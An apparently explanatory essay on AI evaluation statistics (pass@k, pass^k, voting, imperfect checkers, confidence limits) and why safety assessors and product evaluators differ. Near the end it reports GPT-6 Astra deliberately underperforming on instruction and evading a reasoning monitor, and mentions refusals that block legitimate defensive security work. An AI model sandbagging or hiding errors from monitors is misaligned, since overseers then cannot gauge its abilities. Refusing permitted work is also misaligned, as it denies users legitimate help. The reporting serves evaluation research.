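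People often justify voting by Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns jurors who vote independently between two verdicts. Adding jurors raises the jury's accuracy toward 100% if each juror is right with a probability above one half, and lowers it toward zero if that probability is below one half. *Odds Law* (2026) derives both this result and a version for many answers, which has a less strict condition because the right answer only has to beat each rival separately. That is why a model with p = 0.30 can win the vote on a question with eight possible answers but would lose it on a yes-or-no question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that the right answer can win with even 20% of the votes if all the wrong answers differ.

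The comparison with a jury can also mislead, because ten attempts by one model share the same misconceptions.

### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that pass@k can keep rising after voting has levelled off. It reports 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% (126 of the 128 problems) at 10,000.

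They also tried three ways of choosing an answer without an answer key. One was majority voting, another took the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) rated highest, and the third weighted the votes by those ratings. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the same outputs and found that majority voting got about 43% of the problems right, compared with an average of 27% for a single attempt. Voting was well worth doing, but nearly all of the gain came from the early samples. The right answer was evidently the most common one on about 55 problems. On roughly 70 others, the model produced the right answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, but a wrong answer was more common.

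A perfect verifier would have picked the right answer to those problems too. The gap between pass@k and voting accuracy is therefore the most that any verifier could add by choosing among the same attempts. Here it was about 40 points at 100 attempts and 55 at 10,000. A team deciding whether to build a verifier can first measure this gap on a sample of questions with known answers. If the gap is only two points, even a perfect verifier would hardly be worth building.

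The 55 points may be slightly too high, because some of the right answers may have come from bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%. They didn't check the reasoning on MATH, where the model got some problems right in fewer than 1% of attempts.

*TRACE* (2026), on search agents, divides the accuracy of any method that picks one of k outputs into two factors:

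accuracy = pass@k × chance of picking a right output when there is one

*GRACE* (2026) measured both factors for a system that answers questions about tables of data. The system generates four candidates, compares them in a tournament, and can reject them all. In 263 decisions, at least one candidate was right 77.6% of the time, and in those cases the system chose a right one 86.3% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 66.9%. Picking a candidate at random scored 62.9% and voting scored 63.1%, so the system closed about a quarter of the gap between voting and the 77.6% ceiling. The estimated gain over voting was 3.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.3.

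### Newer models

Voting helps less when a model is nearly always right, and it may not be able to fix the errors that remain. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave several models five attempts at each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they were usually wrong all five times. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and spoiled none, a gain of 1.7 points. Small models gained 3.9 to 4.9 points, but voting also spoiled more of their answers. For one small model, it corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58.

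Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes a model repeat its mistakes by comparing each Qwen3 model's answers with and without a long chain of reasoning. On 500 MATH problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% when the smaller model reasoned. It rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks.

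By itself, this should make voting less useful for reasoning models. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The distribution of wrong answers matters mainly on those problems. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on the MATH problems, voting over eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned.

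Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its chance of a right answer on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave two small models 64 attempts at each of 198 hard science questions with four options. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%. If 20% of attempts are right and the right answer loses the vote, the user loses a 20% chance of being right. If 40% are right and the right answer wins, the user's chance rises by 60 points. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses, so somebody who asks many questions and cares equally about each should still use voting.

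Voting only on the questions where it helps would be better, but the user has no easy way to find them. On the questions where each model's attempts agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B, which is little better than guessing. These are weak models on hard questions, and agreement predicts correctness much better elsewhere, but an answer that appears in nine of ten attempts doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right.

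Weighting the votes by signs of confidence, such as the probability of the answer or the length of the reasoning, doesn't seem to help either. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted vote returned the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time.

### A checker that makes mistakes

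Many users have only an imperfect way to check answers, such as a few tests for a program or a second model that reviews the answer. Wrong outputs sometimes pass these checks, and generating more attempts can't fix that.

In 1,000 attempts at the imaginary benchmark's task with p = 0.02, the model produces about 20 right outputs and 980 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every right output and 5% of wrong ones would accept all 20 right outputs and 49 wrong ones, so 29% of the accepted outputs (20 of 69) would be right.

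Iyengar gives the general formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the user picks at random among the accepted outputs, or simply takes the first one:

chance of ending up with a right output = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Here a is 0.02 and s is 0.069:

| Attempts | pass@k | Checker accepts something | User gets a right output |
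|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 51% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.9% | 29% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 29% |

With ten attempts, this checker is almost as good as a perfect one. By 100 attempts, the user has reached the ceiling of a/s, while pass@k continues to rise. The ceiling would reach 90% only if the checker accepted no more than about one wrong output in 440. The same checker does well on easier tasks because there are fewer wrong outputs to let through. At p = 0.60, 97% of accepted outputs are right.

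Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling with real programs. They had models write solutions to two sets of short coding problems, used each problem's original tests as the checker, and then ran many more tests to find which accepted programs were correct. In one problem, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

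The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For several of the weaker models, an accepted program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries with those tests could raise them to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave one point for a right program, subtracted points for a wrong one that passed the tests, and gave zero if nothing passed. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even ignoring the cost of computing. With a large enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

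On the four-task benchmark, with the same 5% checker and four-point penalty, the average score per task is 0.36 for one attempt, 0.41 for two or three, and 0.25 for ten. If the user keeps retrying until something passes, the average falls below zero. The first few attempts usually solve the easier tasks, so nearly all later retries go to the 0.02 task, where most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong.

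Later results confirm the ceiling but complicate the explanation. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues saw the reverse pattern because they measured something different, the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler and harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. If the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 90%, then at Iyengar's acceptance rates an accepted program is right 78% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

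The tests determine how low the ceiling is. In CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests rarely accepted wrong programs. But Brown and colleagues found that on 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions, the tests rejected some solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. Rejecting correct programs does less damage when the user can retry, because the model may produce another correct program that passes.

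A benchmark can also hide the checker's mistakes. Brown and colleagues raised a model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But they used the same tests to choose the winning attempt and to grade it, so any wrong patch that passed counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues could see the problem only because they used different tests for choosing and grading.

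Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes, as with voting on answers. Iyengar used eight language models to judge answers to MATH problems, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of using one raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy hardly changed. On hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine judgments raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model made 64 attempts.

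Combining checkers more carefully can close part of the gap between voting and pass@k. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) merges the scores of many weak judges and reward models. On one set of college-level questions, its fitted curves level off at 74% for voting, 85% for the combined checker and 99% for pass@k. But a checker that works well on one subject may work poorly on another. Iyengar found that the answer with the highest combined score was right 86–93% of the time on MATH problems but only about 43% of the time on the science questions, where a single judgment by one model did better.

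An evaluator who compares voting with a method that can override it should count the method's successes and failures separately. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) defines a rescue as replacing a wrong majority answer with a right one, and a regression as the reverse. A method with 50 rescues and 40 regressions has the same net gain as one with 10 rescues and no regressions, but it would be much more annoying to a user who had been getting right answers.

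### When there are no votes to count

Voting requires outputs that can match, which long texts rarely do. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could extend to free text if software could tell whether two outputs agree, but the software would make mistakes. With code, a user can run all ten programs on the same inputs and group them by their results. This makes voting possible, but if most of the programs share a bug, the vote will select a program with that bug.

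Majority voting is harder to use when attempts have side effects. An agent that attempts to book a flight ten times may buy ten tickets. The user could have it propose a booking ten times and carry out only the most common proposal, but this works only if the decision can be separated from the action. In a conversation with a customer, the agent's second message depends on the reply to its first, so ten complete attempts would require the customer to start the conversation afresh each time.

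If the user will get one output and use it, pass@1 is the right score. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) reports that ranking models by average accuracy, which estimates pass@1, gave a stable order with fewer attempts than ranking them by pass@k on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

If the product makes several attempts and chooses among them, the evaluator should report the accuracy of that choice, using the same selector and the same k that users will get. Neither pass@1 nor pass@k measures this accuracy, which can be lower than both. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5 sometimes rejected its own correct work, so adding its check to a single attempt lowered the score. Iyengar measured a similar loss for a coding agent that made one attempt at each software issue. The agent fixed 32.5% of the issues without a check,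 but only 25.1% when a language model had to approve the patch first, because the model rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to offer.

That loss may be acceptable if the checker also stops many bad patches. An evaluator can show the trade-off by reporting both the share of tasks on which the user gets an output and the share of those outputs that are right. For the task with a 0.02 success rate per attempt, ten attempts and a checker that accepts 5% of wrong patches, these shares would be 51% and 29%. A user who saw only the pass@10 of 18% wouldn't learn that most of the outputs they receive will be wrong.

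## How large should k be, and how many runs does the estimate need?

The value of k should be the number of attempts somebody will make in practice, or the number of times in a row a job has to go right. Evaluators who have run ten attempts per task often report pass@10 simply because ten is the largest k their data allows. The number of attempts run per task, n, depends on the evaluator's budget, and an evaluator who cares about three attempts can still run a hundred.

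### Choosing k

For an attacker, k is the number of attempts they can make before money, time or a ban stops them. An attacker with $500 can afford 100 attempts at $5 each. But if each failure carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban, the ban comes after 20 failures on average, and fewer than one attacker in a hundred would avoid a ban through 100 failures.

For a user who can recognise a good answer, k should be the number of responses they are willing to try. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often regenerate a response or start a new session until they are satisfied. If someone will try twice more after the first response before giving up, k is 3, and pass@100 is irrelevant to them.

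For unattended work, k is the number of times the job runs before anybody reviews the results. Suppose an agent reconciles invoices every Friday and gets them right 95% of the time. If an accountant checks the books every quarter, the agent does 13 reconciliations between checks, and the chance that all are right is 51%. If the accountant checks every four weeks, k falls to 4 and the chance rises to 81%. The firm can therefore improve its pass^k by checking more often, without changing the agent.

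Any of these estimates of k could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. When the use is uncertain, it's better to publish a curve. For the imaginary benchmark with success rates of 0.95, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02, it looks like this:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 66% | 28% |
| 10 | 79% | 15% |
| 30 | 86% | 5% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.1% |

A curve up to k = n needs no extra runs, because the same n attempts give every point on it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, uses 256 attempts per problem to report pass@k at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions during training. A curve also makes it harder for a developer to pick the k that makes its own system look best. Going beyond n requires a forecast, such as the one Feng and colleagues made for attacks, which depends on an assumption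 about how success rates are distributed.

### What a run of failures can rule out

If ten attempts at a task all fail, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to ten, and so is the usual estimate of its standard error. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, this apparent certainty doesn't establish that p is zero.

To find out what the failures do establish, we can ask how high p could be before ten failures in a row became implausible. Their probability is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is 25.9%. At any higher success rate, such a run of failures would be rarer still. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore 26%. For n failures in n attempts:

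upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly too high for short records (30% instead of 26% for ten attempts) and very accurate for long ones.

| Failures, with no successes | Upper limit on p | Chance of a success in 100 attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | practically 100% |
| 10 | 26% | practically 100% |
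| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

The first row is close to the position with most of the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved.

The 95% in the third row should worry a safety tester. If the true success rate is at the upper limit, n attempts all fail with a probability of 5%, so for any n, an attacker would succeed at least once in n further attempts with a probability of 95%. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts without a success can't rule out that an attacker would very probably succeed in the next 1,000.

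That is the worst case consistent with the record, and the likely outcome is better. If every value of p from 0 to 1 had been equally plausible before the test, the chance of at least one success in n further attempts would be just under half (48% for n = 10). If a developer has already tested a safeguard heavily, low values of p are more plausible than high ones, so the chance would be lower still.

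Still, a tester needs many more attempts than the attacker to show that the attacker is unlikely to succeed. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester needs about 58 × k attempts without a success. For at most a 1% chance, the tester needs about 300 × k. These figures also assume that the attacker repeats the tester's attack and learns nothing from earlier attempts.

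The tester can spread the attempts over many goals, but the conclusion then applies to the average across goals. If ten attempts at each of 100 goals all fail, the average success rate on those goals is below 0.3%, and ASR@10 is below 3%. But one goal could still have a success rate of 26% if the other 99 were at zero, and an attacker who wanted that goal would reach it within ten attempts 95% of the time.

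### What a run of successes can rule out

The same arithmetic works when every run succeeds. GPT-6 Astra finished AISI's Zero Energy simulation in all 11 of its completed runs, which rules out success rates below 76% with 95% confidence. The true rate could still be as low as 76%, and at that rate the model would finish 11 runs in a row only 5% of the time. That hardly matters to somebody asking whether the model can carry out the attack at all, but it matters a great deal to somebody who needs the next 11 runs to succeed.

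Suppose a firm wants a 99% chance that 100 jobs in a row will go right. Then p^100 has to be 0.99, so p has to be about 0.9999, or one failure in 10,000. By the rule above, showing that the failure rate is this low takes about 30,000 test runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if one run fails.

Few firms will pay for that. They could settle for a weaker claim: 300 flawless runs show that p is at least 99%, which guarantees only a 37% chance of 100 flawless jobs. Or they could review the work more often. If somebody checks it after every ten jobs, showing a 99% chance of a flawless batch takes about 3,000 test runs, and the checked jobs can count towards that total as long as nobody changes the system.

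Dividing the 30,000 runs among 100 tasks, 300 each, would show that the average pass^100 on those tasks is at least 99%. But any one task might still fail one time in a hundred.

### Eight successes in ten

Most records contain both successes and failures. Suppose that an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task and an evaluator wants its pass^8. The unbiased estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of eight attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Only one of the 45 groups avoids both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate, a shortcut that treats the observed success rate as p, gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

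It seems odd that the "unbiased" figure is so much lower. The reason becomes clear if we suppose that p really is 0.8, so that the true pass^8 is 16.8%, and consider all the records that the evaluator might have obtained:

| Successes in ten | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
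| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimator gives 100% about one time in nine, so it has to give very low figures the rest of the time to be right on average. The plug-in estimate happens to be exact for the record with eight successes, but on average it is 12 points too high.

With ten attempts at a single task, the unbiased and plug-in estimates are both too noisy to use, each with a standard deviation of about 30 points. Even with 100 attempts, the unbiased estimate would have a standard deviation of 7 points. The unbiased estimate is more useful when an evaluator averages over many tasks. On a benchmark of 100 tasks like this one, with ten attempts at each, the standard deviation of the average falls to 3 points, but the plug-in estimate's bias stays at 12 points.

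*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents on simulated users, misreads this estimate. It describes an agent with an 80% success rate, based on eight successes in ten runs, and takes the 2.2% to be the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. If the success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. If we know only that the agent succeeded in eight of ten runs, and every value of p was equally plausible beforehand, the chance is 17.0%. Both figures assume that the eight users bring the same task, which real users seldom do.

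It would be more honest to report the count with an interval. Eight successes in ten runs give a 95% interval of 44% to 97% for p, and so 0.2% to 82% for pass^8. Agarwal and colleagues do this elsewhere in the same paper, giving an interval of 14% to 69% for a rate based on three successes in eight.

### How much a benchmark score moves

With hundreds of tasks, much of this noise averages out, but enough remains to make close comparisons unreliable. Many developers run each task once and report the result as pass@1. In the 60,000 SWE-Bench-Verified runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, these single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in one scaffold, so two teams that each tested it once could report scores 3.6 points apart.

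A claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single pass may therefore be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With the typical standard deviation they measured, 1.5 points, each system needs 2 passes to detect an improvement of 5 points, 9 to detect 2 points, and 36 to detect 1 point. Halving the improvement to be detected roughly quadruples the number of passes needed.

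The scores would vary even more between passes if all tasks were equally hard, because tasks that a system always or never solves add nothing to the variation. DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% average in the other scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points.

All of this concerns the score on one fixed set of tasks. For other tasks of the same kind, the choice of tasks adds a second source of error, and Milletarì and Kundu derive how the two combine. For M tasks with n attempts each:

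variance of the score = (v + q/n) / M

Here v is the variance of p between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the noise in a single attempt. Running more attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, as in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation. With 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, the standard error is 6.8 points, and even unlimited attempts at those tasks would only reduce it to 6.5. Making one attempt at each of 400 tasks would reduce it to 2.5. From their simulated data, Milletarì and Kundu estimated a standard error of 7.3 points with the correct calculation and 2.5 with one that wrongly treated each attempt as a separate task.

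An evaluator who wants to estimate pass@1 for a whole class of work should usually add more tasks before adding more attempts per task. Adding tasks is harder with pass@10 or pass^10, because every task needs at least ten attempts.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) also recommends comparing two models question by question. Frontier models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so this removes some of the noise without requiring more data. When several questions share a source, such as one passage of text, the paper recommends treating them as a cluster. On some popular benchmarks, doing so made the standard error more than three times as large.

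### Would another metric do better?

Several researchers think that the noise is a reason to replace pass@k. Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian average. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is:

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten failures in ten attempts give an estimate of 8.3% instead of zero, and ten successes give 91.7%. The benchmark score is the average over tasks, and its interval has a nonzero width even when every attempt has the same result. Hariri and colleagues recommend not declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. They ran 20 models on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Even with 80 attempts at each problem, the models fell into only 11 distinguishable ranks.

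The interval is the useful part of the proposal. Hariri and colleagues prove that the average ranks models exactly as plain average accuracy does if all the models get the same number of attempts. The average is a version of pass@1, so it can't replace pass@k for someone who needs to know what happens over k attempts.

Their evidence against pass@k is also weaker than it looks. They judged each metric by how quickly its ranking settled on a "gold standard", and for the real models this was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. A metric that measures something else will naturally agree with that ranking less well. They also ran a simulation with known success rates, in which all the metrics eventually gave the same ranking and pass@k took longer. This does show that pass@k is a wasteful way to estimate pass@1. (Even average accuracy needed about 199 attempts at each of the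 30 simulated questions to separate models with true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% at 95% confidence.)

But the rankings don't always agree in the end. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models with a pass@1 of 50%. Model A has a 50% chance on every problem, while model B always solves half the problems and never the rest. The Bayesian average can't separate them. Yet A's pass@10 is 99.9% and its pass^10 is 0.1%, while both are 50% for B. An attacker would much prefer A, and a firm automating a routine job would prefer B.

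The Bayesian method could also estimate pass@k, but its assumption that every success rate is equally likely would then distort the estimate more. If a system fails a task in all ten runs, the method estimates its pass@10 at 48%. On a benchmark full of impossible tasks, the system would appear to solve nearly half of them.

Liu and colleagues introduced G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a share τ of k attempts succeeds. At τ = 1 it is pass^k, and as τ approaches zero it becomes pass@k. Values in between suit users who can tolerate some failures. An agent with p = 0.8 has only a 3% chance of succeeding in all of 16 attempts, but an 80% chance of succeeding in at least 12 (τ = 0.75).

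Liu and colleagues tested models on competition mathematics with 48 attempts per problem, three times their k of 16. DeepSeek R1 scored 83.6% when at least half of 16 attempts had to be right and 69.5% when all 16 did. DeepSeek Distill Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained to imitate R1, scored 81.2% and 54.5%. These models are old now, but the result shows how a small gap at one threshold (2.4 points) can become a large one at another (15 points).

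Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, which needs no k. It is the share of tasks whose per-attempt success rate is at least τ. On the four-task benchmark, Cover@0.9 is 25% and Cover@0.5 is 50%. A firm deciding which jobs to automate may find Cover@0.95, the share of tasks the agent gets right at least 95% of the time, easier to use than any pass^k.

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k can all be calculated from the curve of Cover@τ against τ. The area under the curve is pass@1. Pass@k is a weighted average of the curve's height, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1), which for large k is almost entirely on success rates near zero. Pass^k uses the weight kτ^(k−1), which is larger for rates near 1. If one system's curve is never below another's, its pass@k and pass^k are at least as high at every k. If the curves cross, the ranking may depend on the intended use.

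Dragoi and colleagues found such a crossing between two training methods, GRPO and GSPO, averaged over five kinds of mathematical problem that differed from the training data. Pass@1 was almost the same, at 17.9% and 18.0%. The GRPO model solved 22.7% of problems at least 20% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the GSPO model. At a threshold of 80% of the time, the GSPO model was ahead, with 15.4% of problems against 12.0%.

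In practice, Cover@τ needs as many attempts per task as the metrics it would replace. Evaluators don't know each task's true success probability, p, so they use the observed success rate. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) points out that when τ is no more than one divided by the number of attempts, a task clears the threshold if a single attempt succeeds. With ten attempts, Cover@0.05 is therefore the same as pass@10. High thresholds have a similar problem, because a task needs ten successes in ten attempts to clear 0.95, and this happens 11% of the time when p is only 0.8. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the agent would appear to be at least 95% reliable on about 11, even though its true reliability is 80% on all of them.

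### Publishing the counts

Evaluators can let readers choose among these metrics by publishing the number of successes and the number of attempts, n, for each task, which for SWE-Bench-Verified takes a table of 500 rows. Readers can then calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to n, or the Bayesian average, G-Pass@k or Cover@τ.

Published averages can't replace per-task success counts. Three scores were enough to work out how many ShellBench tasks GPT-6 Astra passed three times, twice, once or never, but only because it made three attempts at each task. With ten attempts, tasks would fall into eleven groups by number of passes, and three scores would leave most of the group sizes unknown.

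The counts would also let readers drop or reweight tasks. A shop that never splits payments could drop the tasks that involve split payments, and one that mostly handles returns could give return tasks more weight. Readers could also compare two systems task by task, which often reveals differences that the averages hide. In Milletarì and Kundu's banking tasks, reinforcement learning raised the average, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls are probably noise, since only 46 of the changes in either direction were statistically significant. A bank would still want to know which tasks had lower success rates. Milletarì and Kundu recommend publishing enough detail on individual tasks to show such losses.

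Counts are a complete summary only if the attempts are independent. The count is the same whether the failures were scattered over a month or all happened on one afternoon because a provider's server was down. Publishing each attempt's result with its date and settings would let readers distinguish these cases and would take little extra work. The formulas here would still need to change to handle dependent attempts, which Milletarì and Kundu leave to future work.

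Other questions need more than pass and fail counts. Calculating a majority vote requires the answers themselves, and measuring how well a checker chooses requires the outputs it chose from. The counts also include any mistakes the grader made, and they can't show how much harm a failure would do or what would happen with a larger budget per attempt, a different scaffold, or an attacker who adapts.

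In attack tests, publishing the results for each goal could also show attackers where a safeguard is weakest. A developer could replace the goals' names with broad categories, which would still let readers calculate ASR@k for any k up to n. But a reader worried about one goal would have to ask the developer for its results.

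## Why might a safety assessor and a product evaluator choose different metrics?

Suppose an AI system finds and demonstrates a software flaw in 15% of attempts, and that this rate is the same for every target. An attacker who makes 20 attempts succeeds at least once 96% of the time. A customer who needs three attempts to all succeed gets that result 0.3% of the time. A safety assessor can therefore be right to call the system dangerous, and a product evaluator can be right to call it unfit to sell for unattended use.

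Measuring the success rate more precisely probably wouldn't bring the assessor and the evaluator closer to agreement. If the 15% comes from 3 successes in 20 test runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is 3.2% to 38%. Even at 3.2%, the attacker has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and even at 38%, the customer gets three successes in three attempts only 5% of the time.

### Which way is it safer to be wrong?

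A safety assessor does less harm by overestimating a system than by underestimating it. If they underestimate it, a developer may release something that helps criminals, whereas an overestimate leads the developer to restrict a harmless system. A product evaluator does less harm by underestimating the system, because customers will rely on whatever the evaluator approves. From the same 20 runs, the assessor should therefore plan for a success rate near 38% and the evaluator for one near 3.2%.

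The safety assessor and the product evaluator should each decide how cautious to be by comparing the harm of wrongly approving a system with the harm of wrongly holding it back. If a wrong release would do 50 times as much damage as a needless restriction, the assessor should restrict the system whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If selling a bad product costs a firm four times as much as delaying a good one, the evaluator should wait until they are 80% sure that the product works.

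Needless restrictions do make a model less useful. According to OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version of the model refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. OpenAI also warns that its extra safety checks can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a clear case of deliberate overestimation. OpenAI gave the model four tests of practical laboratory knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The model refused some of the questions, and OpenAI scored the tests both ways, first counting refusals as failures and then as successes:

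| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Only the tacit-knowledge result depends on the choice. OpenAI uses the higher score, which it calls a "conservative upper bound", because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and an attacker might get around the refusal. A product evaluator would count the same refusal as a failure, since a scientist with a legitimate question would get no answer.

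The upper bound rises the more a model refuses, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training, so the adjusted figures are a poor guide to whether a new model has more knowledge than the last one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested GPT-6 Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. This would give about 86% on the tacit-knowledge test, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. OpenAI avoided the problem in several of its tests of more dangerous biological abilities by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

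Assessors also have to consider that a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told it to avoid detection as well, and a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of the deliberate errors made by the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

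The experiment shows that a run of failures may be weaker evidence than it looks, although it doesn't show that either model would sandbag unprompted, because both were following instructions. A working exploit is much harder to fake than a wrong answer, so an assessor has good reason to give one success more weight than several failures.

### What a success is worth and what a failure costs

Whether another attempt is worth making depends on the value of a success (V), the cost of a failure (F) and the price of an attempt (c). If the success rate is p, one more attempt gains, on average:

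p × V − (1 − p) × F − c

This is positive when p is above a break-even rate of:

(F + c) / (V + F)

According to Help Net Security, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's Zero Energy simulation took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Suppose an attempt by the 15% system also costs $168. If an attacker can sell a flaw for $10,000 and loses only the $168 when an attempt fails, the attacker breaks even at a 1.7% success rate. If a customer gains $2,000 from a right result and loses $20,000 by relying on a wrong one, the customer breaks even at 92%. At 15%, the attacker would make a good profit on average, while the customer would lose far more than they gained.

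This attacker should keep trying until something works or the money runs out, so the assessor needs pass@k, with k set by the attacker's budget and the price. With $2,000 they can afford 11 attempts at $168 each, which gives them an 83% chance of success. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429. At that price they could afford only four attempts and would have a 48% chance. The fall in price makes the attacker much more likely to succeed even though the system still fails 85% of the time, so an assessment can go out of date without any improvement in the success rate. (These are median costs of successful runs, and failed ones could cost more.)

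The attacker's calculation also changes if failures have consequences. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an alarm. If a failed attempt on a real network made the attacker lose access worth $5,000, the break-even success rate would rise from 1.7% to 34%, and attacking with the system that succeeds 15% of the time would lose money.

A product evaluator needs pass^k when one failure makes the other results useless, for example if the customer can ship a product only after the system has correctly reviewed all three of its components. If each wrong result instead costs the customer $20,000 regardless of the other results, the average loss depends only on pass@1, even though each failure is expensive.

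### The same job can call for different metrics

A product team may want the score that an assessor of attacks would use. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports success both in a single attempt and within four:

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts | Share of failures that retrying removed |
|---|---|---|---|
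| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 29% |

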